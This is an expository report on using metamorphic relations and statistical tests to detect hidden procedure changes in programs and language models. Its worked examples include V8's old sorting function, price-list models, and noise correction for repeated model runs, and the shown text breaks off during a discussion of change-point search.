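# Using metamorphic relations to detect hidden regime changes in AI models

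## Metamorphic relations, regimes and the question that joins them

Metamorphic testing checks software when nobody knows the right answers in advance. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output responds as it should. For example, swapping the start and end of a journey on a map of two-way roads should leave the shortest distance unchanged, whatever that distance is. A rule like this, which links the outputs of two or more related inputs, is called a metamorphic relation. Software engineers have applied such rules to compilers, search engines and scientific programs since the late 1990s, and to large language models in recent years.

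The same rules might also help detect when an AI model switches from one procedure to another. A model can handle some inputs one way and others another way, much as a person recalls 6 × 7 from memory but works out 67 × 48 on paper, and the switch may not be visible in the answers alone. A relation that holds on one side of the switch and fails on the other could show where it happens. This use is still a proposal rather than an established method. It draws on software testing, statistics and research into the inner workings of neural networks, and most of the evidence for and against it comes from studies of other questions.

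### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any means of telling whether a program's output for a given input is correct. A printed multiplication table can serve as one for a pocket calculator. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker argued in 1982 that many programs have no oracle that a tester could use in practice, although testing methods usually assume there is one. This is called the oracle problem, and it is common because people tend to write programs to get answers they don't already have.

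In route-finding, a tester can easily check that each road on a proposed route exists, but it is hard to confirm that no shorter route does. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) point out in *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field, that a tester could confirm a shortest path by listing every path between the two points, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of points on the map. Encryption software that does arithmetic on enormous numbers presents the same difficulty, as do compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions.

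Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, lists four difficulties that language models add: outputs are open-ended, several responses to one input may be valid, small differences in context matter a great deal, and the same input can give different outputs on different runs. People can label correct answers by hand, but models are so sensitive to phrasing that a tester may need millions of inputs to gain real confidence, and the labellers may disagree on what "correct" means.

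### Chen's answer

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), the paper that started the field, proposed building new tests from ones that had passed. Testers had mostly ignored passed tests and studied the ones that exposed an error. The proposal's working assumption is that the program still contains an error that the first test missed.

One of their examples is binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the number, and repeating. Suppose a bug makes the search skip one entry whenever it moves to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the faulty program still correctly finds 25 in position 6. Chen and colleagues then search for its two neighbours, 18 and 40, which are in positions 5 and 7. The faulty program reports that neither is in the list.

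Later work put the idea into a general form. Let f be the function that the program should compute. In the version that Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, use, a metamorphic relation is an implication from an input relation Rᵢ to an output relation Rₒ, over two or more inputs:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

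A metamorphic relation pairs an input relation with an output relation that should hold whenever the input relation does. The tester starts with a source input and makes a follow-up input from it. A violation occurs when the input relation holds but the output relation doesn't. The violation rate is the share of tested input groups that produce a violation.

The sine function makes a good worked case, with the relation sin(π − x) = sin x. Here the input relation is x₂ = π − x₁ and the output relation is f(x₂) = f(x₁). Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2004), in *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond*, do the sum in degrees, so that π becomes 180. The source input is 57.3 and the program returns 0.8415. The follow-up input is 180 − 57.3 = 122.7 and the program returns 0.8402. A tester with no table of sines can't say whether either number is right, but they can't both be, so the program is faulty. (The first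 is in fact correct to four places. The relation gives no way of knowing that.)

The obvious alternative, testing a few inputs whose answers are well known, can miss faults. Chen and colleagues describe a faulty sine program that gave the correct answers at 0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2. They then used those five values as source inputs for ten metamorphic relations. The program violated two of the relations at 0, four at π/6, six each at π/4 and π/3, and seven at π/2. Results also varied by relation. The relation sin(π − x) = sin x failed for two of the five source inputs, and a more elaborate identity in three variables failed for all five. The relation sin(x + 2π) = sin x never failed, so a tester who had used only that one would have passed the program.

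A metamorphic relation needs at least two different inputs. The rule that a sine lies between −1 and 1 concerns one input at a time, so it doesn't count, and neither does running one input through several versions of a program. The output relation needn't be equality. If a database query asks for records that meet condition A or condition B, dropping B should return a subset of the original results. The follow-up input may also depend on the source output. For example, if a program's shortest path from a to b passes through c, the distances from a to c and from c to b should add up to the distance from a to b, but the tester can't choose c until the program has returned the path. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues therefore defines a metamorphic relation more broadly, as any necessary property over the inputs and outputs together. The implication above is the common special case.

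Satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary for a program to be correct, but not sufficient. For example, a sine program that always returned 0 would satisfy sin(π − x) = sin x every time.

An older study by Chen and colleagues planted faults in a shortest-path program and compared how well different relations exposed them. Swapping the start and the end, one of the simplest relations available, worked best. Relabelling the points on the map did less well. They explain that after a relabelling the search goes through much the same steps as before, so a fault tends to spoil both answers in the same way, whereas after a swap the search starts from the other end and takes different steps. They advise choosing relations that make the second run as different as possible from the first. They were not writing about regimes, but their advice is relevant because two runs differ a great deal when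 the program handles the source input by one procedure and the follow-up by another.

### Regimes and their boundaries

A regime is a region of inputs over which a model produces its answers by one procedure. A regime boundary is the place in input space where one procedure gives way to another, either sharply or gradually.

Ordinary programs are full of regimes. Chen and colleagues print a short program, as an example for another purpose, that raises a number u to the power v. It has three:

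- If v is 0, the program returns 1.
- If v is a positive whole number, it multiplies by u, v times over.
- For any other v, it uses the formula uᵛ = e^(v ln u), and it finds ln u by adding up the series (u − 1) − (u − 1)²/2 + (u − 1)³/3 − … until the terms become tiny.

They pair this program with the relation uᵛ × uᵛ = (u × u)ᵛ. With u = 1.5 and v = 2, both sides equal 5.0625, so the relation holds. With the same u and v = 0.5, both sides should equal 1.5, but the program never returns an answer. The series for ln u converges only when u is at most 2, and the follow-up input has u = 2.25. Its terms therefore grow, and the loop stops only when they become tiny. Tests with whole-number exponents would not have revealed this failure, however many were run. Chen and colleagues don't discuss it, but it follows from the code they print.

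A hidden regime change occurs when a program or model switches procedure between inputs and neither its specification nor an accuracy score reveals the switch. The specification of the power program would presumably be "return uᵛ", which doesn't indicate that the program uses three methods. The code at least shows those methods, whereas researchers studying a neural network have to find the circuit, the part of the computation responsible for a behaviour, by experiment.

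If described coarsely enough, every program has only one procedure, the program itself, so it makes sense to speak of two regimes only after specifying which differences in the steps count. This is easy for the power program, because repeated multiplication and summing a series have little in common. For a network, people can disagree about which differences count.

Two other kinds of change are easy to confuse with this one. During training, a network may switch from one way of solving a task to another, which researchers study by comparing saved copies from different stages. A company may also replace one version of a model with the next. For that case, Terragni recommends rerunning the same set of metamorphic relations whenever the model or its prompt changes, and watching for drift in the failure rate. In both cases the model changes while the input stays fixed, whereas this report is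 about a single finished model whose procedure depends on its input.

### A sorting function with two regimes

V8 is the engine that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, in Google's Chrome browser. For about a decade, its sorting function had a regime boundary that surprised programmers.

The trouble concerned ties. Suppose a programmer sorts an alphabetical list of dogs by rating. A stable sort keeps dogs with equal ratings in alphabetical order, while an unstable sort may shuffle them. According to V8's *Stable Array.prototype.sort*, a post about the eventual fix, the JavaScript specification long let each engine choose which kind to use, and some engines used a stable sort for short lists and an unstable one for longer lists.

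V8 was such an engine. It used insertion sort for short lists and quicksort for longer ones. Insertion sort takes the records one at a time and moves each one left past any record with a larger key (the value being sorted by). A record stops when it reaches one with an equal or smaller key, so tied records keep their original order. Quicksort picks one record as a pivot, moves records with smaller keys to one side of it and records with larger keys to the other, and repeats the process on each part. These moves can change the order of tied records.

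One metamorphic relation for sorting is that appending a record whose key is larger than all the others should not change the order of the others. The source input is the original list, and the follow-up input is the list with the extra record. When the list grows from five records to six, V8 uses insertion sort both times and the relation holds.

The relation can break when the list grows from ten records to eleven. This can be traced by hand in the old source code, which Google still hosts. If ten records, A to J, all have the same key, insertion sort leaves them in the order A B C D E F G H I J. Appending K, which has a larger key, makes the list long enough for quicksort. The code compares the first, middle and last records (A, F and K) to choose a pivot. It picks A, puts F first and A second, and moves B to F's old position. The remaining records, except K, all tie with the pivot, so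 no later step restores the order. The result is F A C D E B G H I J K.

Both outputs are correct sorts, since their keys never decrease from left to right. An accuracy check of the keys therefore passes on either side of the boundary and does not reveal the change of procedure. Checking the outputs against the specification of the time would not reveal it either, because that specification allowed either order.

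The violation therefore doesn't expose a bug. In the strict sense of the 2018 review, the relation isn't a metamorphic relation of "sorting", because a correct sort under the old specification didn't have to satisfy it. A tester looking for faults needs a relation that every correct program obeys, but a tester looking for a regime boundary only needs a relation that one procedure obeys and the other doesn't, whether or not a specification requires it.

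A graded series, meaning a set of inputs made from one source by increasing steps of the same change, gives a fuller picture. Here each step adds one record. The same hand trace, with all the keys in the source list tied, gives this:

| Records in source and follow-up | Methods used | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | insertion sort for both | holds |
| 9 and 10 | insertion sort for both | holds |
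| 10 and 11 | insertion sort, then quicksort | fails |
| 11 and 12 | quicksort for both | fails |
| 12 and 13 | quicksort for both | holds |
| 13 and 14 | quicksort for both | fails |

The relation first fails exactly at the boundary. It then fails at every other step, although the method no longer changes, because quicksort's choice of a middle record shifts each time the length goes from odd to even. The boundary is therefore where the unbroken run of successes ends. A single violation, for example at lengths 13 and 14, would not identify a boundary. If the records all had different keys, there would be only one correct order, and the relation would hold at every length even though the method switched. Determining what a violation proves about the underlying procedure is harder than this example suggests.

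The documents about V8 don't reliably show where the boundary was. A 2008 patch on Chromium's code-review site introduced insertion sort for lists of up to 22 records. The later source code sets the limit at 10, but the comment above it still gives 22. In a history of the function, V8's developers describe the short lists as those with fewer than 10 records, but the code also uses insertion sort for lists of exactly 10. Someone who ran the graded series on that later version would have found the boundary between 10 and 11 records without reading any of these documents.

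The two regimes ended when Zünd (2018), in *[array] Move Array.p.sort to Torque and use TimSort instead of QuickSort*, replaced quicksort with a stable method. The change reached users in Chrome 70, and the JavaScript specification now requires a stable sort.

### Size, wording and refusal

For AI models, three ways of changing an input matter most. The first is changing its size, by making numbers longer or adding steps to a problem. The V8 case is an example. Changes in size are the easiest to study because size comes in even steps and, for arithmetic, the right answers are known.

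A paraphrase asks for the same thing in other words, so it should get the same answer. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, whether one sentence implied another. It answered that the first neither implied nor contradicted the second, but when they paraphrased the input, it answered that the first did imply the second. One of those answers must be wrong, and we can tell this without labelled data. The two answers don't show whether the model also used a different procedure for the paraphrase.

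The last is refusal. Developers train language models to decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon, so the boundary between answering and declining is deliberate. Developers want that boundary to depend on what the person is asking for. The corresponding relation is that rewording a request without changing what it asks for should not change whether the model helps or refuses. If a change of tense or politeness flips the decision, the boundary also depends on something else.

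Hidden changes of this sort matter for safety because nobody can test every input. Relying on a finite set of tests means assuming that the program treats untested inputs much like tested ones, and that assumption may fail at a regime boundary. V8's account of the sorting function describes how programmers would test their code, see a stable result, and then get an unstable one in production when the list was slightly longer. Official tests also missed the instability. muhin (2010), in *[v8] mark Array.prototype.sort tests which verify if sorting is stable as passing*, marked a set of stability tests as passing after a change had made V8's sorting stable for lists of up to 22 records. According to the same note, V8 still sorted larger lists with quicksort, which did not keep the sort stable.

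More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because a million short lists would all have passed too. A developer who checks a model's refusals only on short, plainly worded requests has the same problem. If the model handles long or oddly worded requests by another procedure, a perfect score on the short ones is weak evidence about the rest. The developer also needs tests from the other side of the boundary between the two procedures, and must first know roughly where that boundary is to build them.

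## What a violation can prove about the procedure behind it

To find a regime boundary with metamorphic relations, a tester has to infer a change of procedure from a broken relation. A shop's price list shows how this inference works and where it can fail.

Suppose a shop charges 10 per item on orders of up to nine items, and 8 for every item on orders of ten or more. Let g₁(n) = 10n be the small-order rule and g₂(n) = 8n the bulk rule. A customer who sees only the totals tests the relation that adding items to an order should never lower the total. The relation holds from five items to six, where g₁ prices both orders and the total rises from 50 to 60. It fails from nine items to ten, where the rule changes from g₁ to g₂ and the total drops from 90 to 80.

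More generally, let a model compute g₁ on region A and g₂ on region B. If the source input x and the follow-up input x′ both lie in A, the relation tests g₁ alone. If x lies in A and x′ in B, the relation compares the output of one procedure with the output of the other. When the outputs are numbers, the difference between them splits into two parts:

g₂(x′) − g₁(x) = [g₁(x′) − g₁(x)] + [g₂(x′) − g₁(x′)]

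The left-hand bracket is the change g₁ would have produced had it stayed in use. The right-hand bracket is the gap between the two procedures at the follow-up input. From nine items to ten, the brackets equal +10 and −20, so the total falls by 10. From nine to twelve, they equal +30 and −24, so the total rises by 6 and the relation holds even though the procedure has changed.

A violation therefore proves a change of procedure only if g₁ would have satisfied the relation at x′ had the model still used it there. The tester can't observe this, because the model doesn't run g₁ at x′. The best the tester can do is check that the relation holds on many pairs inside A and assume that g₁ would also satisfy it at x′.

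### The four cases

All four combinations of whether the procedure changes between two inputs and whether the relation holds can occur. The last row of the table needs a different shop, which charges 30 − n per item on an order of n items.

| Procedure | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| same | holds | 5 to 6 items: 50, then 60 |
| changed | fails | 9 to 10 items: 90, then 80 |
| changed | holds | 9 to 12 items: 90, then 96 |
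| same | fails | 15 to 16 items in the other shop: 225, then 224 |

The other shop calculates every total with one formula, so it has no boundary. Its totals are 224 for 14 items, 225 for 15 and 224 for 16, and they keep falling from there. A graded series would still show an unbroken run of successes that ends between 15 and 16, the same pattern that marked the boundary exactly in V8's sorting function.

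Outputs after a violation can help show whether the procedure changed. In the bulk-discount shop, the relation starts holding again after ten items (80, 88, 96), so the series has a single failure with successes on both sides. A simple formula is less likely to produce an isolated failure than a steady decline, so an isolated failure is better evidence of a switch. It still isn't proof, because one elaborate formula with a dip at ten could produce the same totals. A tester who infers a change from outputs always assumes something about how complicated a single procedure is likely to be.

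The opposite mistake is to miss a change that did happen. Sometimes this is bad luck with the step size, as with the jump from nine items to twelve, but it is unavoidable when the two procedures, P and Q, return the same output for every input. A metamorphic relation is a set of permitted combinations of inputs and outputs. For any inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the combination (x₁, …, xₙ, P(x₁), …, P(xₙ)) is identical to the one with Q in place of P, so the relation permits both or neither. The same is true of a program that uses P on some inputs and Q on the rest, even if the follow-up inputs depend on the source outputs, since equal outputs lead to equal follow-ups. For example, if a shop multiplied for small orders and added item by item for large ones, no relation on the totals could expose the switch.

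P and Q need to agree only on the inputs that the tester tries. So if each question has one right answer, a model that answers correctly on both sides of a boundary will never violate a valid relation there. Violations can reveal a boundary only when the model makes mistakes in at least one of the regimes, or when the task allows several right answers, as sorting tied records did.

### Paths through ordinary programs

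For ordinary code, "procedure" can be defined precisely as the path a run takes through the program's branches. Software testers have studied the borders between these paths for decades.

In 1980 the computer scientists Lee White and Edward Cohen published a strategy called domain testing. A program's branch conditions divide its inputs into domains, and all inputs in one domain follow the same path. A domain error puts a border in the wrong place. If the shop's programmer writes "more than ten" instead of "ten or more", an order of exactly ten costs 100 instead of 80, and every other order still comes out right. Testing with random orders would rarely reveal this error. White and Cohen therefore put test inputs on each border and a tiny distance away from it. With two input variables and a straight border, two points on the border and one just off it are enough to show that any misplacement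 is small.

They had to assume, among other things, that the paths on the two sides of a border compute different functions. Otherwise a misplaced border would not affect any output. Their tester also reads the borders from the code and can tell whether each output is right. Someone looking for a hidden regime change in a neural network doesn't know the borders at the start, and often has no oracle for checking the outputs.

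When a metamorphic relation stands in for the oracle, it matters whether its two runs follow different paths. *Case Studies on the Selection of Useful Relations in Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2004) introduced the advice, mentioned earlier with the shortest-path program, to make the two runs as different as possible, but it didn't define "different" clearly. The word could refer to paths, data flow or the amount of code that a run covers.

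Cao, Zhou and Chen (2013) defined and measured dissimilarities between runs in *On the Correlation between the Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations and Dissimilarities*. Similar runs tend to go wrong in the same way, as noted earlier, and the paper adds that they are also more likely to miss the faulty code together.

One of Cao and colleagues' measures counts the branches that one run takes and the other doesn't. For each of 83 faulty programs, they calculated every relation's average distance on this measure and its violation rate, then correlated the two. The programs ranged from a 95-line shortest-path program to bash, a command interpreter of nearly 60,000 lines. Some of the relations for bash amount to paraphrases, such as replacing one kind of loop in a script with an equivalent kind or inserting blank spaces before a closing bracket. The researchers suspected in advance that inserting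 spaces would expose little.

The correlation between how much two runs differed in the branches they executed and the violation rate averaged 0.75 across the seven groups of programs, and the lowest was 0.54. Counting statements instead of branches reduced the average to 0.28. For a set of student-written big-number calculators, the statement-based correlation was −0.71, meaning that relations whose runs differed in more statements had lower violation rates. With the total share of code covered by the two runs together, the average correlation was below 0.35 for five of the seven groups. The measured difference between two runs therefore depends heavily on what one counts, even in programs whose code can be fully inspected.

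This is decent evidence that a relation which crosses many branch borders tends to expose more faults. It is weaker support for inferring a border crossing from a violation. The correlation is between averages over many tests, so it doesn't show which path any single pair took. It also exists only because the programs were faulty, since a correct program never violates a valid relation, however far apart the runs are. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues, which covers this work, also describes experiments to find the most effective relations as partly contradictory.

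### Checking every pair of paths

For small programs, we can do better than averages. In *Semi-Proving*, Chen, Tse and Zhou (2011) run a program on letters instead of numbers, so that each path through the program yields a condition on the letters and a formula for the output. For every pairing of a source path with a follow-up path, they check whether the two conditions can hold together and, if so, whether the relation holds between the two formulas.

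Their example is a program with six paths that returns the median (the middle value) of three whole numbers a, b and c. The relation is that swapping b and c shouldn't change the median, and the method proves this for all whole numbers. The program's first branch checks whether the second number is smaller than the third, so the two runs take different paths unless b and c are equal. Almost every input is therefore a "changed, but holds" case.

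They then delete the program's last check, which leaves five paths, one of them faulty. The program still returns 1 for the input 1, 0, 2, but it returns 0 for 1, 2, 0. Beyond this one failure, the method reports the condition b < a < c, which describes infinitely many failing inputs. It also finds that the same two paths satisfy the relation when b = a < c. For example, 1, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 1 both give 1. An ordinary metamorphic test can thus send one run down the faulty path and the other down a different path without detecting the fault.

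Some relations always keep the source and follow-up runs on the same path. For example, another of their programs estimates the area under a curve, and one relation for it raises the whole curve by a constant. This changes the answer but not the path. Such a relation may be useful for checking the arithmetic within each path, but it could never locate a boundary between paths.

Semi-proving can supply the premise that the shop's customer lacked, by showing that a relation holds for every pair of inputs that follow the same path through a program. A violation of that relation then proves that the two inputs followed different paths.

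Chen and colleagues also tried semi-proving on a text-replacement program of about 500 lines, testing four relations on 32 versions with planted faults. The relations exposed failures in 18, 16, 8 and 10 versions. Two of the 8 versions that violated the third relation violated none of the others. A tester who runs a graded series with one relation and sees no violation has therefore learned rather little. Semi-proving can also fail on complicated loops, arrays and pointers, and the tester can then check only a selection of paths.

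### A fault or a wrong guess

These studies use relations in the strict sense, so a violation means that the program has a fault. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, carry this strict reading over to language models. In one of their examples, a model that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative shouldn't change its label when "The movie is good" becomes "The movie is excellent". As with the paraphrase that changed GPT-4's answer, a violation shows that at least one label is wrong but leaves the model's procedure open. (Some apparent violations are only noise, because the model's answers vary from run to run.)

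*Metamorphic Relations for Enhancing System Understanding and Use*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, proposes a looser reading called metamorphic exploration, in which a relation is a user's guess about an unfamiliar system. A failed guess teaches the user something about the system. In their example, a student searches Google for American inventors in English and then in Chinese, expecting similar lists. Thomas Edison comes first in the Chinese search but isn't in the top five in the English one. Another user might have correctly guessed that the lists would differ, since Chinese readers may care about different inventors. On this reading, relations are more or less informative rather than valid or invalid.

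Researchers guessed that sorting search results by price from low to high, and then from high to low, should give the same items in reverse order. They tested this on 65 large commercial websites, and only five passed.

On Amazon, a search for "women dress" reported 160 results sorted one way and 851,077 sorted the other. The researchers alternated between the two orders, running each ten times, and got the same two numbers throughout. Tests on other days gave similar results, so changes to the stock couldn't explain the gap. They suspected that Amazon might use different search or approximation algorithms for the two orders, or that outside components on different servers were involved, but they couldn't confirm either without access to the system. If the first suspicion was right, they had used a metamorphic relation to find a hidden regime change, though they didn't describe it that way.

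Walmart's site violated the same relation for a more mundane reason. It found 223,534 products for "women" but would display only 1,000. Sorting by ascending price showed the 1,000 cheapest products, and sorting by descending price showed the 1,000 most expensive. A single procedure, which sorts the products and then cuts off the list, explains both outputs. The researchers worked this out by paging to the end of the results, because the violation alone would not have distinguished this case from Amazon's.

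The researchers came closer to isolating a cause with Google Maps. They sent the same search, for branches of the bank HSBC near each of 58 Australian towns, to two of Google's servers, which returned equal numbers of results for only 25 towns. Because they had chosen the server themselves, they had good grounds for attributing the differences to it, although they reached one of the servers through a connection in the United States, which may also have affected the results. Strictly, this wasn't a metamorphic test, since the input stayed the same and the system changed. But it was more informative about the cause because the researchers altered the procedure directly instead of inferring a change from the outputs.

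Looking for regime boundaries requires some of this freedom, as V8's sorting function showed. But a guess that fails everywhere can't locate a boundary, even if a curious user learns something from it. The tester first has to show that the relation holds reliably in one region, away from its edges.

### Observing more than the answer

The proof that some changes are invisible applies only to what the tester records. If the tester records more than the answer, a change from one procedure to another stays hidden only if the two match on everything recorded.

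Testers can apply a metamorphic relation to the probabilities of a model's answers. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some providers let users see these numbers. A model might answer "yes" to both a question and its paraphrase, but with a probability of 0.99 for one and 0.55 for the other. These outputs satisfy a relation that requires the same answer but violate one that requires similar probabilities.

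The kind of mistake a model makes can also hint at the procedure it used. Someone who misremembers the times table may give 6 × 7 as 48, the neighbouring entry, while someone who works out 67 × 48 on paper and drops a carry gets a number that is wrong in a particular column. If a model's errors shift from one kind to the other as the numbers grow, that suggests it has switched procedures, even if its accuracy stays level. The tester needs to know the right answers to classify the errors, so this method suits arithmetic better than essays.

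Response time can distinguish procedures that compute the same function. V8's two sorting methods return identical lists when all the keys differ, but their work grows at different rates as the list gets longer. Timing is less promising for language models. A standard model does roughly the same computation for each token, whether the question is easy or hard, and the delay a user sees also depends on how busy the server is. The number of tokens a model writes before it answers is probably a better guide.

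All of this makes a change harder to miss. It doesn't solve the problem of the second shop, because one unchanged procedure can also become slower or less confident as its inputs get longer.

### Whether a neural network has paths

The results on ordinary programs depend on branches, and a standard neural network has hardly any. It does the same multiplications and additions for every input of a given size. The distance between two runs on inputs of the same size would be about zero by the branch count that Cao and colleagues used, and the network would have a single path.

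Even ordinary code can change behaviour at points where it has no branch. Chen and colleagues warn that a symbolic tool may "prove" the relation (a/b) × (b/c) = a/c for a division program without mentioning that b must not be zero. Division by b is undefined at b = 0 whether or not the programmer wrote a branch for that case.

The closest literal counterpart to a path is the pattern of active units. In many networks, each unit passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For a fixed pattern, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, so the patterns divide the input space much as branch conditions do. But a network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ patterns, and two ordinary inputs will almost always differ in some unit. If every difference counted as a change of procedure, nearly every pair of inputs would cross a boundary and the idea would be useless. Most large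 language models also use smoother units, which have no sharp point at which they switch off. Some language models contain real branches, where a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, but two sub-networks may compute much the same thing.

So the analogy needs a coarser grouping of the network's internal states. Inputs in the same group should rely on the same parts of the network in the same way, and a small change to an input should usually leave it in its group. If researchers disable the parts that one group relies on, that group's answers should get worse, with the others mostly unaffected. Only experiments on a network's circuits can establish this.

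A further condition is that a single procedure determines the answer on any given input. A program that takes one branch or the other meets this condition, but a network may not, because it can run two procedures in parallel and add their results. Its output is then closer to w(x)g₁(x) + (1 − w(x))g₂(x), where the weight w(x) may change gradually from 1 to 0 instead of jumping.

Suppose the shop in the price list example phases in its bulk discount, so that w falls evenly from 1 at five items to 0 at fifteen. Between those points the total is 11n − 0.2n², which rises with every item, from 50 to 120. The relation that more items never cost less now holds throughout, although the shop still begins and ends with the same two rules. A stricter relation, that each extra item adds the same amount, would expose the transition. Each extra item adds 10 below five items and 8 above fifteen, but in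 between the increase shrinks from 8.8 to 5.2.

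## Separating a real change from noise and finding where it occurs

The shop in the last section always charges the same total for the same order, but a language model's answers to the same prompt can vary from run to run because it usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. When two answers differ, a tester has to work out how much of the difference is noise before asking whether a regime boundary is involved.

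The procedure below combines standard statistical methods and is one way to do this. Zheng and colleagues write that metamorphic testing for language models still needs repeated runs, comparisons of whole answer distributions and significance tests, and they note that existing studies often run each input only once or a few times.

1. Choose a relation that holds reliably on inputs far from the suspected boundary. For addition, swapping the two numbers should not change the sum.
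2. Build a graded series. Start from a short sum such as 47 + 38 and give each number one more digit at every step.
3. Run each source and follow-up input several times.
4. Subtract the disagreement that the model shows with itself.
5. Search the series for the level at which the violation rate changes.
6. Confirm the change on fresh inputs that played no part in the search.

Here both inputs in a pair have the same number of digits, so they are normally on the same side of a boundary. The violation rate changes along the series if one procedure breaks the relation more often than the other. Pairs that straddle the boundary, like V8's lists of ten and eleven records, need the same correction for noise when the program is a language model.

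### Subtracting the model's disagreement with itself

The model gives the i-th possible answer with probability pᵢ on the source input and qᵢ on the follow-up input. If runs are independent, one run of each gives the same answer with probability Σpᵢqᵢ, so the two disagree with probability 1 − Σpᵢqᵢ. The self-disagreements, which are the probabilities that two runs on the same input disagree, are likewise 1 − Σpᵢ² for the source and 1 − Σqᵢ² for the follow-up.

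Excess disagreement is the disagreement between source and follow-up minus the average of the two self-disagreements:

(1 − Σpᵢqᵢ) − ½(1 − Σpᵢ²) − ½(1 − Σqᵢ²) = ½Σpᵢ² + ½Σqᵢ² − Σpᵢqᵢ = ½Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The excess disagreement is zero when the two inputs give the same distribution of answers, and positive otherwise. For example, a model that answers "yes" or "no" by coin toss disagrees with itself half the time. Comparing its answers to a question and a paraphrase would also show 50% disagreement, so the excess is zero.

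Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 98% of the time and to its paraphrase 70% of the time, so p = (0.98, 0.02) and q = (0.70, 0.30).

- Source and follow-up disagree with probability 1 − (0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.30) = 0.308.
- The source disagrees with itself with probability 1 − (0.98² + 0.02²) = 0.0392.
- The follow-up disagrees with itself with probability 1 − (0.70² + 0.30²) = 0.42.

The average self-disagreement is 0.2296, which leaves an excess of 0.0784. The raw disagreement of 30.8% thus shrinks to 7.8 points, and about three quarters of it was noise. (The 7.8 points are not the share of answers that changed. The "yes" rate fell by 28 points, and squaring makes the excess smaller than that.)

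The tester has only a limited number of runs and doesn't know p and q. Putting the observed frequencies straight into ½Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² overstates the excess. With m runs of each input and no real difference between them, the formula gives, on average, the self-disagreement divided by m. If the self-disagreement is 42% and there are ten runs of each input, the formula gives an average excess of 4.2 points when the true excess is zero. The tester can remove this bias by counting disagreements only between pairs of separate runs, never comparing a run with itself.

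Auditors of AI services already use the same quantity for another purpose. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measures the distance between two sets of outputs with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of outputs within each set to the similarity between the sets. If only identical outputs count as similar, the discrepancy for a given prompt is Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², which is twice the excess disagreement. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this squared distance to compare the tool choices of a trusted model and a suspect one.

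Exact matching works for short answers. Two runs of an essay prompt almost never match word for word, so all three disagreements are close to 100% and the excess is close to zero whether or not anything has changed. Gao and colleagues therefore count the positions at which two texts have the same token or character. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares the answers to an original and an altered prompt using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The method gives the size of the shift and a p-value, the probability of a shift at least that large if the alteration had no effect. This completes steps 3 and 4 for one pair of prompts, and a boundary search would repeat it at every level.

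If a provider returns a stored answer whenever the tester repeats an input, the self-disagreement will appear to be zero, and the correction will leave the excess too large. Fireworks AI, one of the companies that Gao and colleagues audited, disclosed that it used semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar prompts.

### Real differences that are not boundaries

With enough runs, almost any rewording produces a statistically significant difference. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two wordings that differed in little more than the dots after the initials. Over 168,700 runs of each, the model answered "Yes" 87.0% of the time to one and 94.8% to the other. The p-value is practically zero, but answers to different wordings disagree only 0.6 percentage points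 more often than answers to the same wording do on average.

Acharyya and colleagues compare a changed question with a set of harmless rewordings. They estimate the "yes" rate for each rewording and count the changed question as different only if its rate is further than some threshold from the nearest of those rates. They built the set by varying Fisher's title, the form of his name, the verb ("was a" or "worked as a") and the occupation ("statistician" or "biostatistician"). This greatly reduced false alarms from the dots, and the test could still detect a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist".

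The method requires a lot of computation. Two million runs was the smallest budget that brought the error bound below 10%, and the full experiment took about 20 million runs and cost about $200, on a model far smaller than today's leading ones. But the same idea can be used in a boundary search. The harmless set would consist of pairs from a part of the series where the tester has good reason to think the procedure stays the same. A pair from elsewhere would count as evidence of a change only if its members differed by more than those in the harmless pairs do.

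Differences in difficulty are harder to deal with, because a follow-up that is merely more difficult than its source also produces an excess. Suppose the source is a plain question and the follow-up is the same question in the middle of a page of irrelevant text. A single procedure that sometimes loses track of its position in long texts could answer the first correctly 98% of the time and the second 70% of the time. The excess is again 7.8 points, and the tester cannot tell from p and q alone whether the model has switched to a worse procedure. The tester needs further evidence, some of which comes from the shape of the series.

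### Searching the series for a change point

In an invented example, a tester applies the swapped-addition relation to 200 pairs of inputs at each length from two to nine digits. The tester counts a pair as a violation if its excess disagreement is above a threshold set in advance. Each input is run ten times, for a total of 32,000 runs. The violation rate is 4% at every length from two to five digits and 22% at every length from six to nine.

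Violations rise from 8 out of 200 at five digits to 44 out of 200 at six. The combined rate is 13%. If that were the true rate at both lengths, the difference between them would have a standard error of √(0.13 × 0.87 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0336. The observed difference is 0.18, or about 5.4 standard errors (z ≈ 5.4). Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 11 million comparisons.

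However, the tester didn't know in advance where to look, so they compared seven pairs of neighbouring levels. At the usual 5% standard, which requires z to be at least 1.96, seven independent comparisons would give at least one false alarm about 30% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by seven, which raises the required z to about 2.69. A z of 5.4 is still well above that threshold. A z of 2.2 would have passed as a single planned comparison but fails as the largest of seven.

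A change-point search uses more of the data because it compares all the levels below each possible cut in the series with all the levels above it. It then picks the cut with the largest z.

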